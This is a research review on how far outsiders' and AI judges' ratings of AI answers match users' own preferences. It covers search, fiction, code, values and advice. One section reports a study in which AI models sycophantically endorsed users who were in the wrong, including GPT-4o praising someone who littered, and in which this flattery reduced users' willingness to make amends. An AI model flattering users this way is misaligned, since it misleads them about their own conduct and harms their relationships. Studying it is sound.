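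These complaints have several sources. A reply can be too short for a user's goal or for a user's taste, and we can't tell which from the scores. The user experienced the wait for a slow reply, which is easy to overlook in a transcript. Anyone would consider outdated information a fault, but the user who spotted it may have known the subject better than the outsiders did. The outsiders gave the lower score in only four cases. In one of these, the user listed the same faults as they did but still scored the dialogue highly.

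Chu and colleagues cite one earlier comparison, in which Fu and colleagues also found weak agreement between users and crowd workers. That study used search conversations built on a set of reading-comprehension questions. In both the film study and the search study, outsiders had the most trouble telling when a user was displeased.

### Reading a user's feelings and purposes from the text

Before outsiders can judge an answer on a user's behalf, they have to work out what the user wants. In *Authors Should Annotate*, Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested this step separately. They showed people a multiple-choice question about their feelings or motives while they were using a commercial chatbot called Echo. Someone who had asked how to make a blanket, for example, could answer that they wanted to relax, needed a gift, wanted one for themselves or were just curious. Outsiders later read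 the conversation and guessed which of the four options the user had picked.

The comparison covered 1,962 questions from 327 users. Crowd workers guessed correctly 33% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A smaller group of hand-picked annotators, whom the researchers call experts, guessed correctly a little over 42% of the time on a sample of 300 questions. On the 46 questions where all three experts chose the same option, they were right 63% of the time. When three crowd workers agreed, they were right just 37% of the time. Three language models given the same task agreed with each other far more than the experts did (a kappa of 0.36, against 0.12) but were only about as accurate.

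This is good evidence that a message often doesn't reveal its purpose, as the missing-context explanation requires. It is weaker evidence about the gap between users' and outsiders' ratings, because nobody rated an answer. An outsider who wrongly thinks the blanket is a gift may still choose the instructions the user would have chosen. The options also overlap, since a person can make a blanket both to relax and to give away. If both are true and the user picks one more or less at random, outsiders can't work out which one from the message.

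Attentive strangers would probably have scored higher than the crowd workers, who typically finished 30 questions in about nine minutes. Ma and colleagues think this speed suggests that many did not read the conversations in full. The users may have hurried too, since they earned eight cents per answer. To check whether the users' answers were informative, the researchers had language models predict a user's answer from five other answers. The predictions were right 43 to 47% of the time when those five came from the user, and 40 to 44% when they came from the experts. The users' answers therefore carried information, but only slightly more than the experts' guesses. The three lead authors work for the company that runs Echo and promotes this way of collecting labels, so an independent replication would be useful.

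Longer texts give outsiders more information. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Understanding Annotator Perception*, used 1,400 reviews of expensive purchases whose writers had recorded their own feelings and intentions. Two outsiders rated each review on the same points. Their ratings correlated fairly well with the writers' on how pleasant the experience had been and whether it was fair, and worst on how far the writer held circumstances responsible. The correlation was 0.47 for what the writer intended to do next, such as buying again, so the outsiders' ratings accounted for only about 22% of the variation in those intentions. Yeo and Jaidka describe the overall match as "at most moderate". The study used reviews rather than requests to an AI, but its results suggest that outsiders can often tell whether someone was pleased without knowing why.

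### What outsiders judge consistently

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) collected 1,053 sets of ratings, about five for each of 200 text conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Crowd workers took the perspective of the person looking for a film and scored each conversation on 18 qualities, including usefulness, trust and rapport.

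The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations and not from the raters. For an average over k raters it is

R = D / (D + E/k),

where D is the variance between conversations and E is the variance due to raters and random error. For usefulness, D made up 28% of the total variance. One rater's score therefore has a reliability of 0.28, and the average of five has a reliability of 0.67. For rapport, the share was 15%, and five raters reach only 0.47. By the same formula, it would take eleven or twelve raters to judge rapport as reliably as five judge usefulness. The least reliable quality was how human the recommender seemed, at 0.41.

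These figures measure how far outsiders agree with each other, not how far they differ from users, because the people who had wanted a film recommendation gave no ratings in this study. Low reliability could mean that the raters saw rapport differently, or that the 200 conversations were much alike in rapport, which makes D small however good the raters are.

Scores for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system again rose and fell together, which Müller and colleagues call a halo effect. A rater's score for "usefulness" may therefore be mostly a general impression. When the analysis ignored differences in how strict raters were, the reliability of a single rater fell to zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Counting exact matches between a user's score and an outsider's, which gave 33% in both the film study and the search study, also ignores differences in strictness, so it exaggerates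 how much the two people's preferences differ.

### Advice, when the user may be the one who is wrong

In the search dialogues, users mostly noticed faults that outsiders missed. With advice about a user's own quarrel, outsiders may notice faults that the user misses, because the user may welcome an answer that takes their side.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000, but eleven AI models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. The news site The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was acceptable. The most popular human reply explained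 that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The researchers then tested how people respond to such answers. In one experiment, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those with the affirming version rated its replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, an increase of about 9%. They also felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

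Participants often described the affirming chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they believed they were getting an impartial opinion, they were mistaken about what they were rating, and an outsider who preferred the disapproving answer might have served them better. The higher ratings might instead just show that people like comfort when they are upset, which would be a goal as valid as any other.

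Private knowledge can't explain the whole effect either. In two further experiments, 1,605 participants imagined that they were the person in one of four conflicts taken from the forum, so they knew no more about the other person or the history than the voters did. They still rated the affirming reply higher, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other, and reading it made them feel more in the right by 1.5 to 2 points. Raters in several of the studies of outsiders were also told to judge as if they were the user. They may have taken on the user's bias as well as the user's needs, and would then agree with the user more often because they shared the user's error.

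However, none of these experiments measures the gap between users' own ratings and outsiders' ratings. The Reddit voters judged what people had done, not the AI answers, and nobody outside the experiment judged the participants' own conflicts. Some of the 800 participants were presumably in the right, so the affirming answer was accurate for them. Each participant also saw only one version, so we don't know how many would have chosen the affirming reply if they had seen both. There was no neutral version for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference in ratings was also modest. An increase of 0.46 points, or 9%, implies that the disapproving chatbot averaged about 5 out of 7, so most participants did not reject criticism outright.

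### What users expect before they see an answer

One of the imagined-conflict experiments also varied who had supposedly written the reply. Participants rated the quality of the same text 0.64 points higher when they believed it came from a person rather than an AI. An outsider with a different belief about the source would have given a different score for reasons unrelated to the answer itself.

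Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, studied how users' expectations of a model affect their ratings over a longer session. Each of 162 participants worked with one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, each read a page that described the model accurately, as a more capable one or as a less capable one. Participants who read the inflated description initially rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read the deflated one. After three tasks, the difference was smaller but still present.

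The description had no detectable effect on the quality of what people produced with the model, as scored by GPT-5. Those quality scores also did not predict how a participant's opinion of the model changed over the session (standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and ease of use, and 0.11 for intelligence, neither distinguishable from zero). Whether the model had met the participant's expectations did predict this change, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50, as did gains in the participant's confidence in working with the model.

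This suggests that users' expectations are a source of disagreement, separate from goal, background and taste. A user who expected little may be delighted with a message that an outsider, who sees only the message, finds ordinary. But the evidence that quality doesn't matter is weaker than it looks. GPT-5's quality scores correlated at only 0.30 with human raters' scores, and the human raters agreed with each other no better. Scores this noisy could obscure a real link between quality and users' opinions, although they did separate the stronger models from the weaker ones.

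Participants also rated the model as a whole rather than particular answers. Morabito and colleagues argue that the votes behind public leaderboards partly measure expectations too. That is less likely on Arena, where visitors vote before learning the models' names, unless they recognise a model from its style. Expectations should matter most when users rate a single answer from an assistant they already know, such as by giving a thumbs-up in ChatGPT.

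### How little of this concerns today's assistants

Much of the best evidence comes from research on films, product reviews and human agents. Only a few studies have asked both users and outsiders to judge what an AI assistant wrote. Two of them are the small checks on Arena votes, which give no separate results for personal or creative requests.

Two other studies deal with personal matters. In *Substance over Style* (2025), people talked to AI coaching agents and answered questions about the experience, and experts then read all 155 transcripts and answered the same questions. Users and experts agreed with each other more than either group agreed with an automatic rater. Users and experts agreed least on questions about motivational interviewing, a style of coaching that helps people find their own reasons to change. However, the experts scored whole conversations rather than choosing between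 candidate answers.

*AttuneBench* (2026) tests how well AI models handle emotional conversations. In its pilot, three outsiders tried to predict which of two replies a participant had preferred. This comes closest to the comparison we need, but the pilot included only seven conversations. One outsider predicted correctly about 64% of the time. That person had also been the participant in one of the seven conversations and, weeks later, matched their own original choices only 60% of the time. One person's repeat choices in one conversation are weak evidence, but they fit the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If users repeat their own choices only about two times in three, an outsider who matches them 64% of the time may be doing nearly as well as anyone could.

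*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) also collected ratings from users and outsiders. Users rated how much they liked a dialogue and how closely its style matched their own, and three outsiders assessed it as if they were the users. The paper is mainly about style, so it doesn't show whether outsiders would choose the right advice.

Coaching and emotional support are the only personal requests with direct evidence on AI answers, and that evidence is thin. These comparisons give no separate figure for stories, poems and other creative writing. They also can't show whether the gap between users and outsiders is larger for some kinds of request, because none had both groups choose among the same candidate answers to factual, creative and advice requests in a single study.

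## Which kinds of request divide people most

Kirk and colleagues steered PRISM's participants towards values and controversial topics because they expected people to disagree most about these. Many researchers share that expectation, and it may be right, but testing it fairly requires several people to judge the same answers to the same request, for facts and code as well as for stories and advice. The candidate answers also have to differ by similar amounts for each kind of request.

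Few studies do all of this. Most compare outsiders with each other, or people who each judge for themselves. These studies still help show where users and outsiders are likely to differ widely, because a divided panel always includes some outsiders who disagree with the user.

### What people wanted from the same web search

People also disagree about which search results are relevant. In *Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search* (2007), Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz had 15 people rate the top 50 results for about ten queries each. Some queries came from the participants' own recent searches and others from a list that included "cancer" and "Bush". Participants marked each page as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to what they personally would mean by the query. Two people rating results for the same query gave a page the same rating 56% of the time.

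One reason was that the same word meant different things to different people. One person wanted information about cancer treatments, another about the star sign. But people disagreed even when their written goals looked alike. Three participants who all wanted information about Microsoft gave matching ratings 62% of the time, and much of that agreement came from the 19 of 50 pages that all three rejected. On the other 31, the published figures imply an agreement rate of only about 39%, and Microsoft's home page was the only one that all three rated the same.

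Teevan and colleagues concluded that the written goals were not detailed enough to distinguish different needs. Someone who wants "information on Microsoft Corp" may be applying for a job, considering an investment or trying to fix a software fault. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody rated the pages a second time, so careless rating could account for some of the mismatch.

In a larger study, *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010) collected 699 sets of ratings from Microsoft employees on 119 queries to find out what people lose when a search engine gives everyone the same list. They scored a list for one person by adding up that person's ratings (2 for highly relevant, 1 for relevant), dividing each rating after the first by the logarithm of its position so that a good page counts for less further down. They then divided the total by the highest score that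 person's ratings allow, so everyone's ideal list scores 1. For two people who searched for "slr digital camera", the best possible shared list scored 0.97 for one and 0.96 for the other, a small loss. The loss grew with the size of the group.

Even so, a better shared list would have achieved much of the possible improvement. For five queries in the 2007 study, each with at least six raters, the best shared list scored 23% higher than the search engine's list, and the best list for each rater scored 38% higher. Five queries are too few for a firm estimate, and the shared list's gain would have been smaller with a larger group of raters.

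In *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008) found that everyone who types certain search queries wants the same thing, while people who type other queries want very different things. Even mostly factual queries, such as "cancer" and "Microsoft", divided people, because a single word can serve many purposes. Requests to an AI assistant are usually longer, so the agreement rates don't carry over directly, but the findings suggest that what a request leaves out may matter as much as its subject.

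### Fiction

Some of the clearest recent figures are on creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed readers pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words. One excerpt was by a trained writer and the other by an AI model, and both imitated a well-known author such as Annie Ernaux or Salman Rushdie. Without knowing which was which, readers judged which excerpt was closer to the author's style and which was better written. Twenty-eight of the readers had trained on university creative-writing programmes, and the other 516 were college-educated members of the public.

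Some of the AI excerpts came from models given only instructions and examples. Others came from a version of ChatGPT that the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, on the author's complete works. The table gives kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, within each group of readers.

| Readers | Question | Instructions and examples only | Fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.58 | 0.54 |
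| Trained writers | Better written | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| General public | Closer to the author's style | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| General public | Better written | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The figures for the models without fine-tuning imply that, given how often each group chose the AI text, two trained writers agreed roughly 83% of the time about style and 77% about quality. Two members of the public agreed about 55% of the time on either question, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

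Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement among the public to "inherently diverse tastes", but it could have other causes. By the noise formula given earlier, readers with identical preferences who reported them correctly only 66% of the time would also agree 55% of the time. Asking the same readers twice would show whether their answers are that inconsistent. Lack of knowledge may also lower agreement, particularly on style, because someone who has never read an author can hardly judge an imitation. The general readers were not simply guessing, since as a group they favoured the AI text for quality, but a shared preference doesn't show that their tastes are diverse.

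The trained writers may have agreed more because they had learned similar standards. They tended to reject excerpts that detection software identified as AI-written, in part because those excerpts contained more clichés. But users may not share those standards.

Researchers have reached opposite verdicts on AI fiction, partly because they chose different readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) groups readers by the features they favour in a text and finds two main types. One consists largely of lay readers, who favour rich language and accessible prose. In some earlier studies, lay readers often preferred AI texts, even to Shakespeare, while literary experts in another study favoured professional writers. So a developer who hires novelists to rate stories may see much less disagreement over the same requests than one who hires members of the public.

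How much people agree also depends on the instructions they are given. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to gather published figures on how well people agree when they apply particular criteria to texts such as stories, jokes, news articles and peer reviews. For 65 criteria that AI models had difficulty conveying to each other, such as "comic voice", they classed human agreement as moderate or high in 76% of cases. The high figures came almost entirely from trained coders who followed a fixed set of rules. Untrained raters, and raters with different politics, agreed far less on the same matters, such as whether a text is sarcastic or whom a satire attacks.

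They also found published measurements for 679 other criteria, and 53% showed low agreement (a coefficient below 0.40). More than a third of the low results come from a single study, in which experts applied 14 pass-or-fail tests of craft to 48 stories and reached kappas of 0.27 to 0.39. Most of the matches between criteria and studies were loose, and none of the figures are about choosing between AI answers. But the figures show that even experts can disagree a good deal about fiction when they judge one story at a time.

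### Code that works either way

Programmers disagree about code too, at least when both versions work. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues assembled 2,944 pairs of Python solutions, each pair solving the same problem. The two solutions differed mainly in one quality: number of comments, how far they split the work into functions, efficiency or readability. Three experts from a pool of 73 rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

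On average, two experts' ratings of the same pair were 1.74 points apart. The gap was widest for comments, at 1.93, followed by separate functions at 1.81, efficiency at 1.67 and readability at 1.49. In one pair, both solutions generated Fibonacci numbers, but one explained almost every step in a comment. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version, and the other two preferred the sparse one. All three had probably noticed the difference, because every expert had first passed a test on identifying which of two solutions had more comments or ran more efficiently.

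Two people who picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 points on average if they used all six points equally. They would differ by only 1.25 if they picked from the four middle points, and by 2.5 if they picked between the two extremes, so the average difference alone can't show whether the ratings for comments were pure chance. The measure also treats a strong and a slight preference for the same solution (0 and 2) as further apart than slight preferences for opposite solutions (2 and 3). Mokhova and colleagues calculated no agreement coefficient, because they did not think subjective ratings should have a correct answer. Their figures therefore don't show whether code divides people more or less than fiction does.

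A technical subject doesn't guarantee agreement. Much of the disagreement may come from missing context. In a separate survey, 25 software engineers said the importance of all four qualities depends on the project and the company. A programmer whose colleagues will maintain the code may want comments that someone writing a throwaway script would delete. When the researchers examined pairs of solutions whose efficiency was disputed, they found that some experts had assumed conditions the problem did not state. Such assumptions matter because one solution may be faster on typical data and the other on the worst possible data.

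The researchers built the pairs so that neither solution was wrong, so the study is evidence about programming style. In everyday use, many coding requests are for repairs, and people will prefer a solution that fixes the fault to one that doesn't, whatever they think about comments. We should expect much more agreement when only one answer works.

### Values and controversy

PRISM's three kinds of conversation make it possible to compare topics. Participants asked more about recipes, travel and popular culture in the unguided conversations, more about relationships, job searches and religion in the values conversations, and more about abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict in the controversial ones.

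People favoured different models depending on the subject. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Refusals may be part of the reason, since participants gave them low scores. Participants also marked down phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though less severely. But length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

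Changes in the ranking from one subject to another also don't show which subjects divide people. If everyone preferred Zephyr on abortion and Claude on recipes, the ranking would change in the same way, even though everyone agreed on which model was better for each subject. The changes do show that a model's popularity depends on what people ask, which is a reason to test models on many subjects.

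Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring disagreement by comparing participants who had written nearly identical requests. Seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked "Does God exist?", for example. Preferences still differed among people who had made nearly the same request, but they had not rated the same answers. Each participant saw answers from up to four of the 21 models, and if the software drew four models at random, two people would see the same four about one time in 6,000. A believer and an atheist may have given different scores because they disagree about God, or because one of them happened to get better answers.

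For the US sample, Kirk and colleagues also calculated a 45% probability that people would choose the most popular model if it appeared beside three others picked at random. The probability would be 25% if all the models were equally good. This figure alone doesn't establish their conclusion that we shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everyone, though the conclusion may be true. If all Americans had the same preferences and the top model wrote the best of the four answers to 45% of requests, they would choose it 45% of the time without ever disagreeing. Noisy ratings would also lower the figure.

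The survey that participants completed before their conversations better supports the usual claim about subjective matters. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that various qualities matter in an AI model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. For reflecting their own values, the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26. People evidently disagree more about whether an assistant should share their outlook than about whether it should get its facts right. Some of the contrast comes from the scale, because scores near the top have less room to vary. The ratings also correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing particular replies, so they are a poor guide to disagreement over individual replies.

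### People can disagree only over the answers they see

PRISM could also understate disagreement about values, because the models' answers may have been too similar. Someone who isn't shown the kind of answer they prefer may pick the best-written one and so appear to agree with everyone else.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, on topics such as travel and writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The researchers prepared the other three so that two took opposite positions on some value and the third was balanced. Most sets of answers covered one of two contrasts. The first was between traditional or religious values and what political scientists call secular-rational values. The second was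 between "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

People's choices varied widely in every country. Most people were near the middle on both contrasts, but a substantial number favoured each of the four combinations of values. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 AI models. In English, almost all the models' answers favoured secular-rational and self-expression values, and they matched only 41% of people's value preferences. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

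Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's choices into a position on the two contrasts, and the 41% are the people who were at least as secular-rational and as oriented to self-expression as the lowest-scoring models. This does not mean that the other 59% would dislike the models' answers, because the averages leave out every time someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, which is when a typical AI answer did please people. Some of the variety in people's positions is also due to chance, though the models' lean to one side is not. If the two contrasts had equal shares of the requests, each person's position on a contrast came from only about seven requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who picked at random among the three prepared answers would typically land about 0.15 from the middle.

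That lean affects what a study can find. When models wrote four answers independently, an average of 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. (Elsewhere the paper reports that such answers were missing in 60 to 80% of cases, a slightly lower estimate.) When the researchers asked one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", the proportions rose to 60% and 53%.

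Two studies of the same people and requests can report very different rates of disagreement if they offer different sets of answers. Suppose 30% of people want a traditional answer to a certain kind of request and 70% want a secular one. When both are on offer, two people chosen at random want different answers with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. If only 15% of a study's answer sets include a traditional answer, and people agree about the rest, the disagreement rate over all sets is 0.15 × 42%, or about 6%. If 60% of the sets include one, the rate is about 25%.

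Zhang and colleagues also tested whether PRISM's answers offered enough variety. They had GPT-4o choose between those answers as someone with particular values would, then trained models on its choices. The trained models hardly moved towards the intended values. When the researchers replaced PRISM's answers with deliberately varied ones, the trained models beat the original models in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the test doesn't measure how strongly people feel, but it indicates that PRISM's participants had few chances to express such values, even in conversations about religion or abortion.

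Other studies also show the effect of the candidate answers. In PRISM, both answers after the opening request came from the same model. They were more alike than answers from different models, and participants scored them closer together. In the fiction study, fine-tuning the model raised the general readers' kappa for style from 0.10 to 0.26 and the trained writers' kappa for quality from 0.41 to 0.67, although the task had not changed. Teevan and colleagues warned in 2008 that the variety and quality of search results affect how differently people behave, apart from any difference in what they want.

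People disagree when both answers are good but suit different wishes. If one answer is excellent and the other is nonsense, everyone will choose the same one, so more variety doesn't always mean more disagreement. The code study included only pairs in which both solutions worked, the fiction study compared trained writers with AI models, and PRISM used whatever its models produced. A ranking of subjects by disagreement in these three studies would therefore largely reflect how the researchers obtained the answers.

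### Advice, plans and plain facts

The best evidence so far is on fiction and programming style, because several people judged the same pairs. The collections on values are much larger, but their ratings don't cleanly separate disagreement between people from differences between answers. There is very little evidence on advice and emotional support. PRISM's values conversations mix requests about relationships and job searches with religion and politics. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues added a separate set of conversations about emotional wellbeing, mainly to compare ways of personalising a model. Even if the average ranking of models were the same for every subject, people could still disagree more about one subject than another.

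There is more evidence on recommendations, though it is older or indirect. The camera search is close to a request for shopping advice. In the film study described earlier, two outsiders guessed whether a third person would like a film, and their guesses agreed with a kappa of about 0.35. That is higher than the general public's kappa for fiction, but the film raters were estimating someone else's verdict from the same record of past scores, while the readers were giving their own opinions. The difference therefore doesn't show that films divide people less than stories do. Neither study covers the budgets, allergies and other people's wishes involved in planning a holiday or a week's meals.

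Testing whether personal, creative and advice-seeking requests divide people more than factual questions do requires separate figures for factual questions, but published figures usually combine them with other kinds of request. In *TaP* (2025), people compared two AI answers to each of 300 prompts, with a tie as a third option, and agreed nearly 80% of the time. That figure covers the whole sample, so it can't show whether people agreed more on factual prompts than on the rest.

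Agreement on factual questions probably depends on whether one of the answers is wrong. If someone asks how long to boil an egg and one answer says forty minutes, almost everyone will choose the other. If both answers are correct, but one is a single line and the other explains how altitude affects the time, people can choose only by length and detail, and they may disagree as much as they do over a story. As AI models make fewer mistakes, more factual comparisons should be between two correct answers, so older figures for factual questions may overstate how much people would agree about current models' answers.

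Community Alignment's shared prompts would allow a direct comparison, because a researcher could sort them by subject and calculate the agreement rate for each. If n people rate a prompt and n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ of them choose each answer, the share of pairs who agree is

A = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

When ten people split 7, 1, 1 and 1, the agreement rate is 42/90, or 47%. A split of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives 20/90, or 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from random choices. People also explained their choice in 44% of the dataset's comparisons. One person, for example, preferred an answer for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. Such explanations could help show whether people who chose different answers had different purposes or different tastes.

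Such a comparison would still not fully separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the answers. The researchers asked for diverse answers to every opening prompt, but a model can vary its reply to a grieving person far more than its reply to a question about the boiling point of water. We could correct for this by comparing only sets of answers that vary by the same amount. That would remove an artefact of the method, but it would also remove some of the real difference between subjects, because some are divisive partly because they allow several good answers.

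## Whether knowing the user's goals and background brings outsiders into agreement

If outsiders judge an answer differently from the user because they don't know why the user asked, telling them should bring their judgments closer to the user's. Some of the experiments below measure whether informed outsiders agree more with each other. Others measure how much a score changes when the judge, usually an AI model, learns about the user. None gives people a real user's goal and background and then compares their choices with that user's own.

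### How much disagreement context could remove

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements between hired raters by cause, which gives a rough limit on how much disagreement context could resolve. They used MultiPref, in which four people compared each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored them. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers drew up ten categories from 100 of these disagreements in each collection. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more to check that they applied the categories consistently.

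| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task, with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: what the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
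| Refusal: both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because one disagreement can have several causes. About a fifth of the disagreements involve a request with more than one valid reading. For example, a user told the assistant to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what a database server does, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Knowing the user's goal would probably settle that disagreement. Knowing the user's background should also help settle disagreements over how technical an answer should be, which is a cause in 10% of cases.

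By this count, context could settle at most about 30% of the disagreements, or about 12% of all comparisons in MultiPref and 8% in HelpSteer2. The share would be lower if these causes often occur together or alongside others. Disagreements about length are harder to classify, because a preference for a short answer can come from a goal or from taste. If they all came from goals, the 30% limit would more than double.

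This limit leaves out cases in which all the raters agree because they make the same wrong assumption about the user. Such cases may be common. Malaviya and colleagues had three AI models examine 3,580 requests from five collections, including Arena's, and all three classified 1,881 of them (53%) as needing more context. Many requests apparently leave something out without causing raters to disagree.

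### Telling outsiders what the user wants

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which knowing the user's goal should help most. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples, each with a request, two answers and a purpose that favours one of the answers. They paired every example with another in which a different purpose favours the other answer. In one pair, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better answer covers vitamins and the history of the dish if the essay is for a nutrition class, but sales if it is for a business competition.

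In a check of 100 examples, people who knew the purpose chose the intended answer 95% of the time when the context was a story about the user, and 97% of the time when it was a one-line criterion. The examples were designed so that, without any context, either answer was equally likely to be the intended one. People can evidently apply a goal they know when the answers differ in how well they serve it. Pitis and colleagues concede that their method made the choice rather easy, and real answers seldom differ so clearly.

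They also used 1,000 real Arena votes, which come from the people who wrote the requests. GPT-4 read each request and its two answers and guessed a plausible context, which the researchers gave to AI judges. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the users from 72% to 77%, and that of a large Llama 3 model from 78% to 79%. When GPT-4 saw the user's vote before writing the context, agreement rose to 86% and 89%, respectively. Context written this way may reveal the vote, so the true context would probably raise agreement by less than these figures suggest. But the gains from guessing were small, which suggests that a judge can't infer most of the relevant context from the request alone.

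Malaviya and colleagues tested people on more ordinary answers. They had AI models write follow-up questions to each of the 1,881 requests, along with a plausible user's replies. For example, a person who asks for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland might have a mid-range budget and be travelling with family. Each request had about nine such details. The study compared three pairs of models, using 100 pairs of answers for each, and three people judged every pair of answers. Some raters saw only the request, and others saw the details too.

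The published agreement figures measure how often a rater sided with the majority of the three raters, which makes agreement look high. Together with the published win rates, these figures imply how often any two raters gave the same verdict, counting a tie as a third possible verdict.

| Models compared | No context | Raters know the context | Raters and models know the context |
|---|---|---|---|
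| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47% | 52% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 39% | 48% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 48% | 51% | 53% |

The first two columns of percentages cover the same answers, so comparing them shows the effect of context. Context raised agreement in all three cases, by three to nine points, but no single increase is large enough to rule out chance. Two people who had read the same nine details about a user still gave different verdicts about half the time.

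Even this modest gain may overstate the effect of knowing a user's goal and background. Before choosing, the informed raters marked which of the listed requirements each answer met, so they shared a checklist as well as knowledge of the user. Some requirements were about length or tone, which may be matters of taste. The checklist led raters to give style as their reason less often and relevance or completeness more often, a shift of about five to seven percentage points. The users were also invented, so the experiment can't show whether informed raters moved towards what a real person would have chosen.

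Malaviya and colleagues also report that context can reverse which model wins. But in all three comparisons, human raters favoured the same model with and without context when the answers stayed the same. They preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context and by 51% to 41% with it. They switched to GPT-4o, by 53% to 33%, only when both models had also seen the context and written new answers. They switched from Jamba to Gemma under the same condition. AI judges reversed their preference in all three comparisons just from seeing the context, although one comparison had been almost tied. An experiment that relies on AI judges may therefore exaggerate how much context would change people's minds.

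### Scoring advice with and without the user's circumstances

A user's background should matter most when the wrong advice can do harm. A fasting plan may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of eating disorders. Researchers have tested this by scoring the same advice twice, once for an unspecified user and once for a specific person.

For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about health and money based on Reddit posts. People who worked in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, each described by 14 facts such as income and debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, and OpenAI's o3 model scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7.

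When o3 rated the answers without any information about the user, it scored them about 5, which the scale labels "safe". When it was told that the user was a highly vulnerable client, it scored the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for both health and financial advice. For clients with medium vulnerability, the score fell by about a point on health advice and did not change on financial advice. For clients with low vulnerability, it stayed at 5 or rose towards 6. The ratings made without context therefore overstated safety most for highly vulnerable clients.

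The researchers then tested whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts to each request and collected new answers. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge without the profile. The choice of facts probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. For each topic, a hundred regular users of AI models ranked the facts they would be most likely to mention, and professionals ranked the facts that mattered most for safe advice. On average, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for money. People may mention less in practice than they say they would, particularly about debt or illness.

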